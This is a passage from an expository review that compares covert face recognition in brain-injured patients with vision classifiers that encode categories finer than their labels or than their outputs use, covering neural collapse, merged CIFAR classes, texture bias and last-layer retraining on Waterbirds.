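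*Knowledge without awareness* (Tranel and Damasio, 1985) reported two more patients, who had frequent and large skin conductance responses to the faces of people they had known but not to unfamiliar faces. This is weaker evidence about identity, because the brain could respond this way to any familiar face without telling one acquaintance from another. Emotion could also produce some of these responses. *Covert Recognition relies on affective valence in developmental prosopagnosia* (Bate and Cook, 2012) argues that in people with lifelong prosopagnosia, the skin response depends on whether a face has positive or negative associations. If so, the response could differ between a loved relative and a stranger even if the brain didn't encode who the relative is.

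Other evidence comes from a patient, PH, who lost the ability to recognise faces after a closed head injury. About four years later, De Haan, Young and Newcombe gave him tasks that did not require him to identify anyone. When he judged whether two photographs showed the same person, he was faster if the person was familiar, though only when the match depended on the internal features of the face. He also sorted printed names into categories while trying to ignore a face shown with each name. The face interfered with his decisions when it came from a different category than the name, even when the faces in the two categories had been matched for appearance. He also learned true pairings of faces with names or occupations better than false ones.

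PH also showed covert recognition of people he first met after his injury, so the effect can't have come entirely from memories formed while his face recognition was normal. Pitcher (2023) recounts similar results from other patients, and Bobes and colleagues (2004) add eye movements to the list of measures that have revealed covert recognition.

These results suggest that PH's brain recognised faces normally but that this recognition did not reach awareness. *Understanding covert recognition* (Burton, Young and colleagues, 1991) showed how something close to this could work. Its model had separate groups of units for known faces, known people and facts about those people. Burton and colleagues weakened the connections between the face units and the person units, but left the face units intact. A familiar face then activated the right person too weakly for the model to recognise them, but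 strongly enough to affect decisions about related names, which matched PH's results on interference and priming.

### A network with damaged vision

Farah, O'Reilly and Vecera (1993), in *Dissociated overt and covert recognition as an emergent property*, put the damage in the recognition system itself. Their network had face units, name units, and semantic units that stood for knowledge about people. One hidden layer linked the face units to the semantic units and another linked the semantic units to the name units, so the network could name a face only through the semantic units. After training the network, they removed units from its visual part, either face units or units in the hidden layer next to them.

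After losing enough of these units, the network often failed to name faces but still showed covert recognition in three kinds of task. It relearned correct names faster than it learned incorrect ones, its activations settled faster for familiar faces than for unfamiliar ones, and faces still influenced its decisions about names.

A simplified example shows how the same damaged connections can explain both the failure at naming and the success on indirect tests, without any blocked output. Suppose ten visual units each add 0.1 to the activation of a person's name, and the network produces the name when the activation reaches 0.7. Removing six units leaves an activation of 0.4, which is too low to produce the name. If each practice trial adds 0.05, the network can relearn the true name in six trials, while a false name that starts from zero takes 14. The remaining 0.4 can also speed up or slow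 down a decision about a printed name.

A linear probe on the four surviving units might still identify the person, because the right name only has to get more activation than the others. Its success would show that the network still encodes identity, but not that the visual part is undamaged. Wallace and Farah (1992), in *Savings in Relearning Face–Name Associations*, had already made this point about the relearning task, which was then the most common test for covert recognition. Patients should learn true names faster if their recognition is intact but inaccessible, but also if it is impaired.

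Evidence from people without brain damage gives some support to the idea of a weak signal. In *Covert Face Recognition without Prosopagnosia* (1993), healthy volunteers had larger skin conductance responses to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones, even when the faces appeared too briefly for them to recognise. Poor input was enough to produce this covert response without a lesion cutting off the recognition system from awareness, although this doesn't show that the same thing happens in patients.

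Bauer's patient is harder to explain this way. If his brain favoured the correct name even slightly, he should have chosen it more often than chance. Perhaps he did, but the test was too small to detect it. Suppose a patient sees 20 faces, with five names for each, and his true success rate is 30% rather than the 20% expected from guessing. He needs at least eight correct answers to reach statistical significance at the usual 5% level, and he will fall short about 77% of the time. But a large gap between the skin response and the patient's choices would still need an explanation, such as a separate route from the face system to the sweat glands, or the patient distrusting his own hunches.

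Young and Burton, who had helped build the 1991 model, objected in *Simulating face recognition* (1999) that the 1993 network reproduced only the findings it was built to reproduce, whereas the 1991 model usually handled new ones. After O'Reilly and Farah responded, Burton and Young listed three remaining disagreements in *Simulation and explanation* (1999): what a model needs to explain, how much it matters that the 1993 network spreads its knowledge of each person over many units, and how to account for "provoked overt recognition", in which a patient begins to identify some faces after seeing several people from the same category together.

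These objections concern whether the 1993 network is a good model of patients. Even if they are correct, it is still unsafe to infer an intact recognition system from covert recognition, because the network is a counterexample. Covert recognition shows that some information about identity survives, but other evidence is needed to establish how much survives and where information is lost.

### Single and double dissociations

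PH succeeded on indirect tests of face recognition and failed on direct ones, a pattern called a *single dissociation*. The usual weakness of a single dissociation is that one task may be easier. If both kinds of test depend on the same recognition signal, moderate damage could leave that signal strong enough for the indirect tests but too weak for naming.

A *double dissociation* also includes cases with the opposite pattern. *Double Dissociation between Overt and Covert Face Recognition* (Tranel, Damasio and Damasio, 1995) reports on four patients with damage to the lower middle part of both frontal lobes. The patients recognised familiar faces normally, but their skin conductance did not differ between familiar and unfamiliar faces.

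This rules out the simplest explanation based on difficulty, in which naming and the skin response both depend on a single recognition signal and neither gets worse as that signal gets stronger. The frontal patients named faces that the prosopagnosic patients could not, so they would have had the stronger signal. Their skin responses should then have been at least as good, but they were worse.

A single recognition system with two outputs would give the same results, so they do not show that the brain has two systems, one conscious and one unconscious. In the frontal patients, the damage could affect only the route to the sweat glands. In the prosopagnosic patients, it could weaken the recognition system itself, leaving enough of a signal for the skin response but not for naming. The double dissociation is therefore compatible with both the account of Farah and colleagues and a blocked output.

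The data behind dissociations also have problems. Neuropsychologists often learn most from unusual patients, and if they test enough people on two noisy tasks, a few will show opposite patterns by chance. Brains also change after an injury. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing a brain region disrupted singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to it recovered their song. A patient tested four years after an accident may be using methods that a healthy brain doesn't.

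### Category information in healthy brains

Researchers can use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to look for the same gap in healthy people. fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Researchers train a decoder on the pattern across many voxels, much as they would train a probe on a network's activations.

Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007), in *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out*, scanned people while they judged which of three categories of shape they had seen. Response patterns contained category information both in retinotopic cortex, the early visual areas laid out like a map of the retina, and in the lateral occipital complex (LOC), a later region that responds to objects. The category patterns were stronger when people answered correctly than when they made mistakes, but only in LOC. Williams and colleagues concluded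 that the brain uses only some of these patterns to perform the task.

The difference between the regions is evidence about where mistakes arise, but weaker evidence that the early patterns are not used. The retina would probably fail the same test, because its response to a shape can be equally good on correct and incorrect trials, yet a person could not do the task without a working retina. If the errors arise between retinotopic cortex and LOC, the early patterns will look unrelated to behaviour even though LOC depends on them.

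De-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) make a similar criticism in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* The primary visual cortex sends its output mainly to other visual areas, so they argue that the relevant test is whether a pattern there changes activity in those areas, not whether it correlates directly with button presses. They also doubt the positive result, because it is unclear which part of the brain could combine signals from all of LOC as the researchers' analysis did.

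The region that predicts behaviour may also depend on the task. MRC CBU's *Does decoding the brain tell us about the mind* (2021) summarises an experiment by Woolgar and colleagues in which patterns in certain frontal and parietal regions, but not elsewhere, predicted what kind of error a person would make. This is a more demanding test than finding a weaker pattern on incorrect trials, because a lapse of attention could also weaken the pattern.

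*Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour* (Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson, 2018) mapped how decoding relates to behaviour across much more of the brain. It used scans from two experiments, each with 15 participants. In one, participants saw 92 objects on a white background, and the scans covered the ventral visual stream, the pathway most closely associated with recognising objects. In the other, they saw 118 objects in natural scenes, and the scans covered the whole brain. Participants did an unrelated task at the centre of the screen rather than categorising the objects.

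At each location, Grootswagers and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate two categories, such as animate and inanimate, using the pattern in a small cluster of voxels. They then measured how far each object's pattern lay from the classifier's boundary. Ritchie and Carlson (2016) call this method *distance-to-bound* in *Neural Decoding and "Inner" Psychophysics*. It assumes that objects far from the boundary provide clearer evidence of their category and so should be quicker to categorise. The reaction times came from 50 other people for each pair of categories, who sorted the same pictures online.

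| Distinction | Voxels where a classifier could decode it | Voxels where distance predicted reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate (92 objects) | 11,745 | 6,410 for animate, 0 for inanimate |
| Face or body (92 objects) | 10,661 | 226 for faces, 0 for bodies |
| Human or animal (92 objects) | 4,863 | 0 for either |
| Animate or inanimate (118 objects) | 8,824 | 2,015 for animate, 0 for inanimate |
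| Food or not food (118 objects) | 1,092 | 0 for food, 154 for other objects |

For animacy, the number of voxels that predicted reaction time was about 55% of the number from which animacy could be decoded in the first experiment, and 23% in the second. The voxels that predicted reaction time were most common in the later parts of the ventral stream. In the second experiment, a classifier could also decode animacy from prefrontal cortex, but Grootswagers and colleagues found no evidence that distance from the classifier's boundary predicted reaction time there.

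The brain may still use the information in the remaining voxels. People can tell humans from animals, so their brains must use some information that separates the two, yet in the row for humans and animals, no voxel predicted how long this took them. The first experiment didn't scan the whole brain, so that information could have been elsewhere. But the ventral stream is the most likely place for it, and the method may well have missed information that was in use. This would happen if, for example, the brain combined signals over larger areas or reaction time did not depend on distance in the assumed way.

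Shape might explain the positive results, because animals tend to have different shapes from tools and furniture, and an object with a typical animal shape might be both easy to decode and quick to categorise. Ritchie and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Using neural distance to predict reaction time*, point out that earlier experiments had not controlled for shape. They varied shape and animacy independently and still found a correlation between neural distance and reaction time. Grootswagers and colleagues call the patterns that predict reaction time only "suitably formatted" for use, and leave the question of whether the brain uses them to experiments that interfere with brain activity.

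### What carries over to artificial networks

In patients, healthy people and vision models, a measurement can distinguish categories that a report does not. Researchers have already given vision-language models tests designed for neurological patients, and the relearning task could be adapted by training a model further. If the model learns the true names of dog breeds faster than shuffled names, it probably encoded something about the breeds beforehand. As the 1993 network illustrates, partial information would produce the same advantage, so the result would not support a stronger conclusion. Shuffled names may also be harder to learn simply because they group dissimilar dogs under one name. A fairer control would keep each breed together and swap the names between breeds.

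The distinction between conscious and unconscious recognition is harder to apply to models. Recognition in patients is called covert when they are not aware of it, and the evidence for that is largely what they say about their own experience. A model's answer, its output scores and the result of a probe are three measurements of one computation, and nothing about them shows that the answer is the conscious one. A mismatch between a probe and an answer therefore does not by itself show unconscious recognition.

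Researchers also have far better access to an artificial network than to a brain. An fMRI voxel three millimetres across in the primary visual cortex contains roughly 40,000 neurons, according to de-Wit and colleagues. They describe a study in which fMRI could not decode the identity of faces in a region where individual neurons fired differently to different faces. Lesions and magnetic stimulation usually disrupt everything a region does. With a network's weights, a researcher can record every unit and intervene on one category at a time.

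The largest difference between PH and most vision models is how the gap between encoding and output arises. PH lost the ability to recognise faces through an injury, so it makes sense to ask which part of a working system broke. Most vision models have not been damaged, so if a classifier trained with the single label "dog" separates the breeds in its activations, the explanation has to come from its training.

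## Classifiers that keep categories finer than their labels

Experiments have found that classifiers trained with several categories merged under one label often still encode differences between those categories, though how well depends on which categories are merged. This happens even though training with a single label such as "dog" does not directly reward a classifier for telling breeds apart. Neural collapse, a well-known pattern in how such networks develop, even implies that differences between breeds should vanish from the last layer by the end of training.

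### Neural collapse

Researchers often keep training a classifier after it labels every training image correctly, because its confidence can still increase. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied this phase in 480 models, covering three types of network and seven image datasets. They found the same pattern throughout and called it *neural collapse*. The activations of all training images with one label gather around their average, the class mean. The class means move to equal distances from their common centre, with equal angles between them. Each row of the classification head lines up with the mean of its class, so the network in effect assigns each image the label whose class mean is nearest to the image's activations.

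The gathering around the mean is the part that matters for finer categories. If h is the activation vector of an image with label c, and μ_c is the mean for that label, the within-class covariance is

Σ_W = average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ

and it shrinks toward zero as training goes on. If it reached zero, every dog in the training set would produce identical activations, and no probe could tell their breeds apart. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) draws roughly this conclusion, and holds that training of this kind severely reduces information other than the label.

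A very small difference between categories can still be easy to decode. Suppose a network places cats at −5 and dogs at +5 along some direction. Among the dogs, Pekinese average 5.01 and Shih-Tzus 4.99, with a standard deviation of 0.002 among photographs of each breed. The variance among dogs is then about 0.0001, compared with 25 between cats and dogs, so by any ordinary measure the dogs have collapsed to nearly a single point. Yet a threshold at 5 would misclassify the breed of fewer than one dog in a million.

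### Recovering merged classes

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, looked for such small differences in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They numbered the classes from 0 to 9 and merged each pair whose numbers differ by 5, which gave five labels: airplane or dog, automobile or frog, bird or horse, cat or ship, and deer or truck. They trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on these labels until it classified every training image correctly, and confirmed that its activations had collapsed into five clusters.

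Each cluster still had two parts, which matched the original classes. To measure how well they matched, Yang and colleagues compressed the activations to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together, and used a clustering algorithm to split the points under each merged label in two. They then trained a linear probe on these reconstructed labels and tested it on new images with the ten original labels. Its accuracy was above 93%, about the same as that of a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels.

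The baseline for this result is about 50%, not 10%, because a network that identified the merged label perfectly and then guessed between its two classes would be right half the time. The procedure also benefited from using the fact that each label contained two classes, and from matching clusters to class names in whichever way gave the highest score. With five pairs there are only 32 possible matchings, so choosing the best one can't account for much of the gap between 50% and 93%.

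The test used new images, which matters because neural collapse is a finding about training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not collapse in the same way on test images, although Yang and colleagues cite other work that found collapse on test images too.

The experiment shows that the network encoded the original classes, but it did not test whether the output used them. This would be easy to test with a linear head. If v is the difference between the average activations for airplanes and for dogs, and W is the head's weight matrix, Wv is the effect of that difference on the five scores.

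Even if Wv were zero, the output would still use the category "dog", because the network has to detect dogs somehow to label them "airplane or dog". Only the distinction between dogs and airplanes would be unused. Replacing the dog information with airplane information should therefore leave the label unchanged, while replacing it with cat information should change the label.

### When the finer classes disappear

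Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with other networks and other ways of merging classes, including on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

| Network | Labels | Original classes separate within a label? |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, arbitrary pairs | Yes, even after 1,000 passes through the data |
| DenseNet-121 | CIFAR-10, arbitrary pairs | Yes |
| VGG-18 | CIFAR-10, arbitrary pairs | No, not even early in training |
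| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, 20 random groups of five | Much more clearly than in natural groups |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, 20 natural groups of five | Only if the classes differ enough |

They have no explanation for VGG-18's failure. The learning rate and the penalty on large weights also affected how distinct the finer classes were.

The last two rows are most relevant to dog breeds. When a natural label covered several kinds of vehicle, the activations for bicycles and motorcycles overlapped, but both were separate from those for buses, pickup trucks and trains. The activations for crabs and lobsters also overlapped.

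In *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024), Hong, Cui and colleagues offer a theory that would explain this. In their mathematical model, an ordinary picture of a dog contains one feature shared by all dogs and one specific to its breed. If there are k equally common breeds, the network encounters the shared feature about k times as often as any one breed's feature, so the units that detect it grow about k times as fast. Once those units are enough to produce the right label, further training does little to strengthen the others. Hong and colleagues prove that a network trained this way responds about k times more weakly to the breed features than to the shared one. ImageNet has 118 dog breeds, so the difference there could be about a hundredfold.

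Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem, but about data in which the merged classes have nothing in common. Each hidden unit starts with a small random response to the centre of each class, and training increases a positive response at a rate roughly proportional to its square. A unit that starts at 0.1 for one class and 0.05 for the other might reach 0.5 and 0.083, so the ratio between its responses grows from 2 to about 6. Some units come to respond more strongly to one class and some to the other, so the two classes produce different activations even though they share a label. The proof covers only a limited period in which these responses remain small, so it explains how finer structure can arise but not why it would outlast neural collapse.

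The two theorems are compatible because they describe different labels. A network trained on "airplane or dog" has to learn two unrelated things, while one trained on "dog" can rely on whatever dogs share. The 93% result is therefore weak evidence of how much a dog classifier encodes about breeds.

*Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels* (2020) trained networks on ImageNet with 11 coarse labels, such as "dog" and "bird", instead of the usual 1,000. It then measured how often an image's nearest neighbour in the activations belonged to the same one of the 1,000 classes. The network trained only on the 11 labels scored lower than one trained without labels using MoCo, a method that teaches a network to match altered copies of the same picture. Adding the coarse labels to MoCo raised the score from 42.8% to 51.4%. Coarse labels evidently help to organise the activations,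 but training on them alone leaves little finer structure that a nearest-neighbour test can detect. A linear probe might detect more, since it can magnify small differences.

### Limited training

Finer classes may also survive because training stops before it removes them. In the network with merged CIFAR-10 labels, ten clusters formed early and came together into five only later, when the gradient was weak. With the usual loss, the gradient on each label's score equals the difference between the label's predicted probability and its correct value, so once the right label has a probability of 0.999, the gradient on its score is only 0.001 in size. *MahaVar* (2026) notes that complete collapse requires training to continue long after the error reaches zero, and *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) argues that variation within a label shrinks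 on a separate schedule from the training loss.

It is unclear whether enough training would erase the finer classes. They were still visible after 1,000 passes, but that is only about three times the usual length in these experiments. *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (Wu and Mondelli, 2025) proves that training can make variation within a label vanish in a three-layer network. The proof takes the images into account, whereas earlier proofs ignored them and treated the activations as free variables. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) found that networks learned features of the subclasses early on and later unlearned them when trained with a different objective, which directly pulls together images with the same label.

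Training on labels does not always lead to collapse. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes a model that learned to match photographs of organisms with their taxonomic names. After extensive training, the model still encoded differences in appearance within a species, in directions perpendicular to the differences between species. A readout that compares species only along the between-species directions would ignore these differences, as one would expect for a category that is encoded but unused. *BioCLIP 2* attributes their survival partly to the number of species, which far exceeds the model's 768 dimensions and so rules out the symmetrical arrangement of class means. The names also place related species near each other from the start.

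### Encoders trained without labels

Meta trained the vision encoder DINOv2 on a very large set of unlabelled images, and its activations still separate object categories. *When Labels Have Structure* (2026) trained linear classifiers on the frozen activations of the large version of DINOv2 to predict the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 92.5% to 96.9%, depending on the training method, compared with 1% for guessing.

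DINOv2 returns activations and no labels, so its output trivially names none of the categories it encodes. An informative answer requires choosing a readout and a task. *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning* (2026), for example, tests frozen encoders by training separate linear classifiers on the same activations. Some identify broad categories such as cars and bananas, some distinguish a 2012 VW Polo from a 2012 BMW M3, and others recognise individual objects or kinds of scene. The scene classifier may well not use information about a car's make that another classifier depends on.

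Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, measured which features of DINOv2 different tasks draw on. They trained a sparse autoencoder to describe the activations for each image patch with eight features, or "concepts", out of a dictionary of 32,000. In matrix form, the activations A are approximately ZD, where Z records how active each concept is and D holds the concepts' directions. A linear head with weights W then computes

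Y = AWᵀ ≈ Z(DWᵀ)

so DWᵀ gives the effect of each concept on each output. Because the head is linear, this also predicts what would happen if a researcher deleted a concept, which makes it a test of use and not only of encoding. Fel and colleagues multiplied these effects by the concepts' average activity and compared three tasks.

The tasks used different concepts, often with little overlap. Dividing an image into objects relied on concepts active along outlines, and estimating depth relied on perspective lines, shadows and changes in fine detail. Classification used a much wider range of concepts. For classes such as rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important concepts was active almost everywhere except on the animal, but it disappeared when the researchers removed the animal from the picture. A heat map of this concept would wrongly suggest that the classifier relied on the background.

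A head that estimates depth can therefore work correctly while ignoring much of what separates a rabbit from a fox. The range for classification may be wide simply because a head with many outputs can draw on more directions, as Fel and colleagues acknowledge. The dictionary also leaves up to 12% of the variation in the activations undescribed, and a head could be using some of that.

### Category information or image similarity

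Pictures of airplanes tend to contain much more blue sky than pictures of dogs. An encoder that gave similar activations to similar images would separate the two without any training on what airplanes or dogs are, and the finer classes might be a by-product of that separation.

Similarity alone does not seem to separate the CIFAR-10 classes well. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) lists linear probes on five models that learned to encode the images without labels, and their accuracy across the ten classes was only 38% to 50%. In the paper's own model, most of the remaining confusion was among animals with similar poses and textures. But these scores are hard to compare with the 93% from merged labels, because the models were of different kinds and the merged labels had already narrowed ten classes to two. Telling airplanes from dogs is much easier than choosing among ten classes,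 and blue sky alone might be enough to distinguish most of those images.

Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022), in *Prune and distill*, give a better reason to doubt that the simplest kinds of similarity explain the result. They compared a trained VGG-16 with an untrained copy and measured how much single units revealed about brightness, contrast and the orientation of edges. Training increased the information about contrast and orientation in the early layers but reduced it in later ones, below its level in the untrained network. Information about object identity rose sharply in the late layers. However, the network had learned from object labels, so the comparison doesn't show what happens to categories finer than the labels. Similarity in texture or overall shape could also survive where brightness does not.

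Yang and colleagues' comparison of natural and random groups does not settle the question either, because classes in a random group were easier to separate but also looked less alike. An ordinary control task would not help, since the members of its arbitrary groups do not look alike.

To test whether a network encodes a category or only general visual similarity, a researcher can compare the category with a second, equally visible division of the same images. Suppose a network learns the label "dog" from photographs of Pekinese and Shih-Tzus, and both breeds appear equally often on sofas and on grass. The researcher selects the photographs so that probes on an untrained copy of the network are 70% accurate for both breed and background. If probes on the trained network reach 90% for both, training has sharpened visible differences in general, not breed in particular. If they reach 90% for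 breed and 60% for background, general similarity cannot explain the difference. The same breed probe should then also work on puppies and drawings, which look quite unlike the photographs it was trained on.

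## Classifiers that answer by texture or background while encoding the object

A classifier may encode the right category but output a wrong one because the picture also contains a texture or background that usually goes with something else. Probes have often found the right category in the activations of such classifiers. Some researchers have also replaced the readout, which gives better evidence than probes about what goes wrong.

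### A cat with an elephant's skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made *cue-conflict* images, which combine the shape of one category with the texture of another. They used style transfer, an algorithm that applies the texture of one image to another, for instance to give a cat the skin of an elephant. The 1,280 images covered 16 categories. All four networks under test had classified the source pictures correctly, so a network that classified the altered cat as an elephant had already classified the same cat correctly in the original picture.

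One of the four was ResNet-50, a larger version of the ResNet-18 used in the experiments on merged labels. It gave "tabby cat" a probability of 71.1% for an ordinary photograph of a cat. When the cat's texture was replaced with elephant skin, it gave "Indian elephant" 63.9%. None of its top three answers was a cat, and their probabilities added up to 99.9%.

Human volunteers saw each image for 300 milliseconds and picked one of the 16 categories. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. Geirhos and colleagues then compared people and networks by their *shape bias*:

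shape bias = answers that match the shape / answers that match either the shape or the texture

People scored 95.9%. The networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%.

The shape bias formula leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained their own ResNet-50, which named the shape on 11.7% of the images and the texture on 48.4%. This gives a shape bias of 19.5%, but the network named neither on the other 39.9% of the images.

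The images may also exaggerate the difference between people and networks. Hermann and colleagues point out that the style transfer algorithm relies on a network trained on ImageNet, so the textures it produces may be especially easy for such networks to recognize. But human volunteers told to go by texture were right only 14.2% of the time, when guessing would give 6.25%.

### Decoding shape from networks that prefer texture

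To test whether such networks encode shape, Hermann and colleagues froze two of them and trained separate linear probes to predict the shape and texture categories of cue-conflict images from the networks' activations. The table shows the probes' accuracy at the last convolutional layer, the last layer that retains spatial information, alongside the networks' own answers.

| Network | Shape probe | Texture probe | Network names the shape | Network names the texture |
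|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77.9% | 65.6% | 19.3% | 32.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 66.2% | 80.9% | 15.7% | 44.9% |

In AlexNet, a network from 2012, the shape probe was more accurate than the texture probe throughout the convolutional layers. In the three fully connected layers that follow, where every unit receives input from every unit of the layer before, the shape probe got worse and the texture probe got better. In ResNet-50, shape accuracy dropped at the final pooling step, which averages each channel over all positions in the image and passes only these averages to the classification head. Averaging over positions probably loses some shape information, because an object's shape depends on where its edges lie relative to one another.

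The shape probes identified the shape about four times as often as the networks' outputs did. Part of that gap is due to training, because the probes were trained on cue-conflict images and the networks were not. The texture probes had the same advantage, and they identified the texture about twice as often as the networks' outputs did, even though the networks classified by texture more often than by shape.

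The shape probes may also have learned to identify individual objects. The collection contains only 160 object photographs, each combined with several textures. Hermann and colleagues held out some objects and some textures for testing, and their test sets contained 40% of the images, the share that results from including every image with either a held-out object or a held-out texture. If they built the sets this way, about three quarters of the test images showed an object that had appeared in training with another texture. A probe that had memorised all of those objects and performed at chance on the rest would score about 77%, almost the same as AlexNet's 77.9%.

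Memory that good is unlikely, but the result doesn't rule it out. A control task that sorts the 160 objects into 16 arbitrary groups would help. Hermann and colleagues report neither this control nor a probe on an untrained network.

A different test compared each image with the five others that had the most similar activations, leaving out any made from the same object or texture picture. Near the end of a version of ResNet-50, texture category was the feature these neighbours most often shared with the image in 60.5% of cases, and shape category was in only 4.3%. Differences in texture dominate these activations, although a linear probe might still detect smaller differences in shape.

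Texture bias depends heavily on the training data. When Hermann and colleagues froze AlexNet's convolutional layers and trained new fully connected layers on ImageNet, its shape bias hardly changed, going from 30.6% to 29.9%. New layers trained on the same kind of photographs evidently develop the same bias. But when they trained ResNet-50 for longer, on images with distorted colours, blur, noise and less severe cropping, its shape bias rose from 19.5% to 62.2%, while its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

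Texture may be so useful on ImageNet partly because the dataset includes many dog breeds, and breeds with similar shapes often have different coats. To test more broadly whether labels make networks rely on texture, Hermann and colleagues trained networks without them. Some of these networks relied on texture less than networks trained with labels did, but others relied on it more, so the labels can't be the whole explanation.

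### Retraining the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) retrained only the network's last layer, leaving the activations that feed into it unchanged. Their main test was Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting photographs of birds onto scenes of land or water. The network has to classify each bird as a landbird or a waterbird. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images, so a network can get most of them right by classifying the background.

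Average accuracy hides this shortcut, so researchers score the four combinations of bird and background separately and report the lowest accuracy. A network that used only the background would be right about every bird in a matching scene and wrong about every other bird, so its worst-group accuracy would be 0%.

Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on Waterbirds. Its accuracy was 98.1% on average and 74.9% in the worst group. They then replaced the classification head with a new one trained on about 500 other images, with equal numbers from all four groups. Worst-group accuracy rose to 92.9%.

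The new head computes W′h + b′ from the same activations h that the old head received. W′ and b′ are the same for every image, so they hold no information about which bird is in a new photograph. That information has to come from h, so the network must have encoded it before the head was retrained. The new head is in effect a linear probe trained on the original task's labels. Because the retraining images pair each kind of bird equally often with each background, the head can't succeed by decoding land or water.

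The activations already contained nearly all the information about birds that the new head needed, and the 500 new images added little. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained all the layers from scratch on those balanced images, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%.

The repair has two drawbacks. First, someone has to label the background as well as the bird in order to balance the groups. The images need not be new, since a head retrained on a balanced selection of the original training images reached 90.2%, but they still need the extra labels. Second, average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. That average weights each group by its share of the training data, where the background usually predicts the bird, so a head that relies less on the background gets fewer answers right.

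### What pretraining contributes

The activations may have encoded the birds well mainly because of ImageNet, whose labels include many bird species. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by leaving out one stage of training at a time.

| Trained on ImageNet | Trained on Waterbirds | Worst group, original head | Worst group, new head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| No | Yes | 6.9% | 53.9% |
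| Yes | No | No head for this task | 88.7% |

With a new head, a network that had never trained on Waterbirds did nearly as well as one that had. A network trained only on the about 4,800 training images in Waterbirds did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reported a similar result, in which an ImageNet network that had not trained on Waterbirds scored 88.2%. The paper advises against using Waterbirds as the main measure of what networks learn, especially after large-scale pretraining.

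The 92.9% is therefore good evidence that this network encoded the kind of bird, but not that a network will learn to encode birds when the background is an easier cue. A test on celebrity photographs gives some support to that stronger claim. The task was to tell blond hair from other hair, and blond men made up only 1% of the images. In a network with no pretraining, a new head raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%. However, hair colour is not a high-level category and may be easier to learn than the difference between landbirds and waterbirds.

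Pretraining can also introduce shortcuts. *ModelDiff* (2022) compared Waterbirds classifiers with and without ImageNet pretraining by adding patches to the images. Pretraining made the classifiers less likely to treat yellow as a sign of a landbird, but it made them treat human faces as one.

A simpler experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues shows why a baseline matters for such results. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a coat or a dress in the bottom half. The clothing determined the correct label, but the digit always matched that label in the training images. The network relied entirely on the digit and scored 0% in the worst group. A new readout could still decode the clothing with high accuracy.

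A baseline network, trained only on the digits and then given a new readout for the clothing, reached 92.1%, about as good as the first network. Filters that distinguish a 0 from a 1 apparently work for coats and dresses too, so the first network's training on pictures of clothing had added little or nothing. Networks trained on images in which the digit matched the clothing only 95% or 99% of the time did beat the baseline. Even a few exceptions seem to be enough for a network to learn the harder cue, although its answers may still follow the easier one.

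### Ignored, outweighed or cancelled

Let v be the difference in activations between two categories, such as waterbirds and landbirds, and let w be the difference between the head's weights for their two labels. The category then changes the gap between the two scores by

w · v = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

When a category is ignored, every term is close to zero. When it is outweighed, the sum of its terms favours the right label, but a texture or background counts more strongly against that label. Large positive and negative terms can also cancel, as they did for shape in the two-unit network.

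In Waterbirds, the background can outweigh the bird in a network's output, but the bird still counts. The original head classified 74.9% of the worst group correctly, whereas a head that ignored the bird would have scored 0%. Removing the background also improved accuracy. A similar network's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% with backgrounds to 93.7% with the birds on plain grey. For another network, trained without any mismatched backgrounds, it rose from 38.4% to 94%.

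Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the score for a whole image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. For example, if a duck adds 2 points in favour of "waterbird" and a forest subtracts 3, the total is −1 and the network classifies the image as "landbird". If the forest is replaced with a plain grey background, only the duck's 2 points remain and the network classifies the image as "waterbird".

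Which cue misleads a network depends on the task, so networks of this kind do not always rely more on backgrounds than on objects. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks to name the background, the bird became the misleading cue. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% with the bird in the picture and 93.1% without it.

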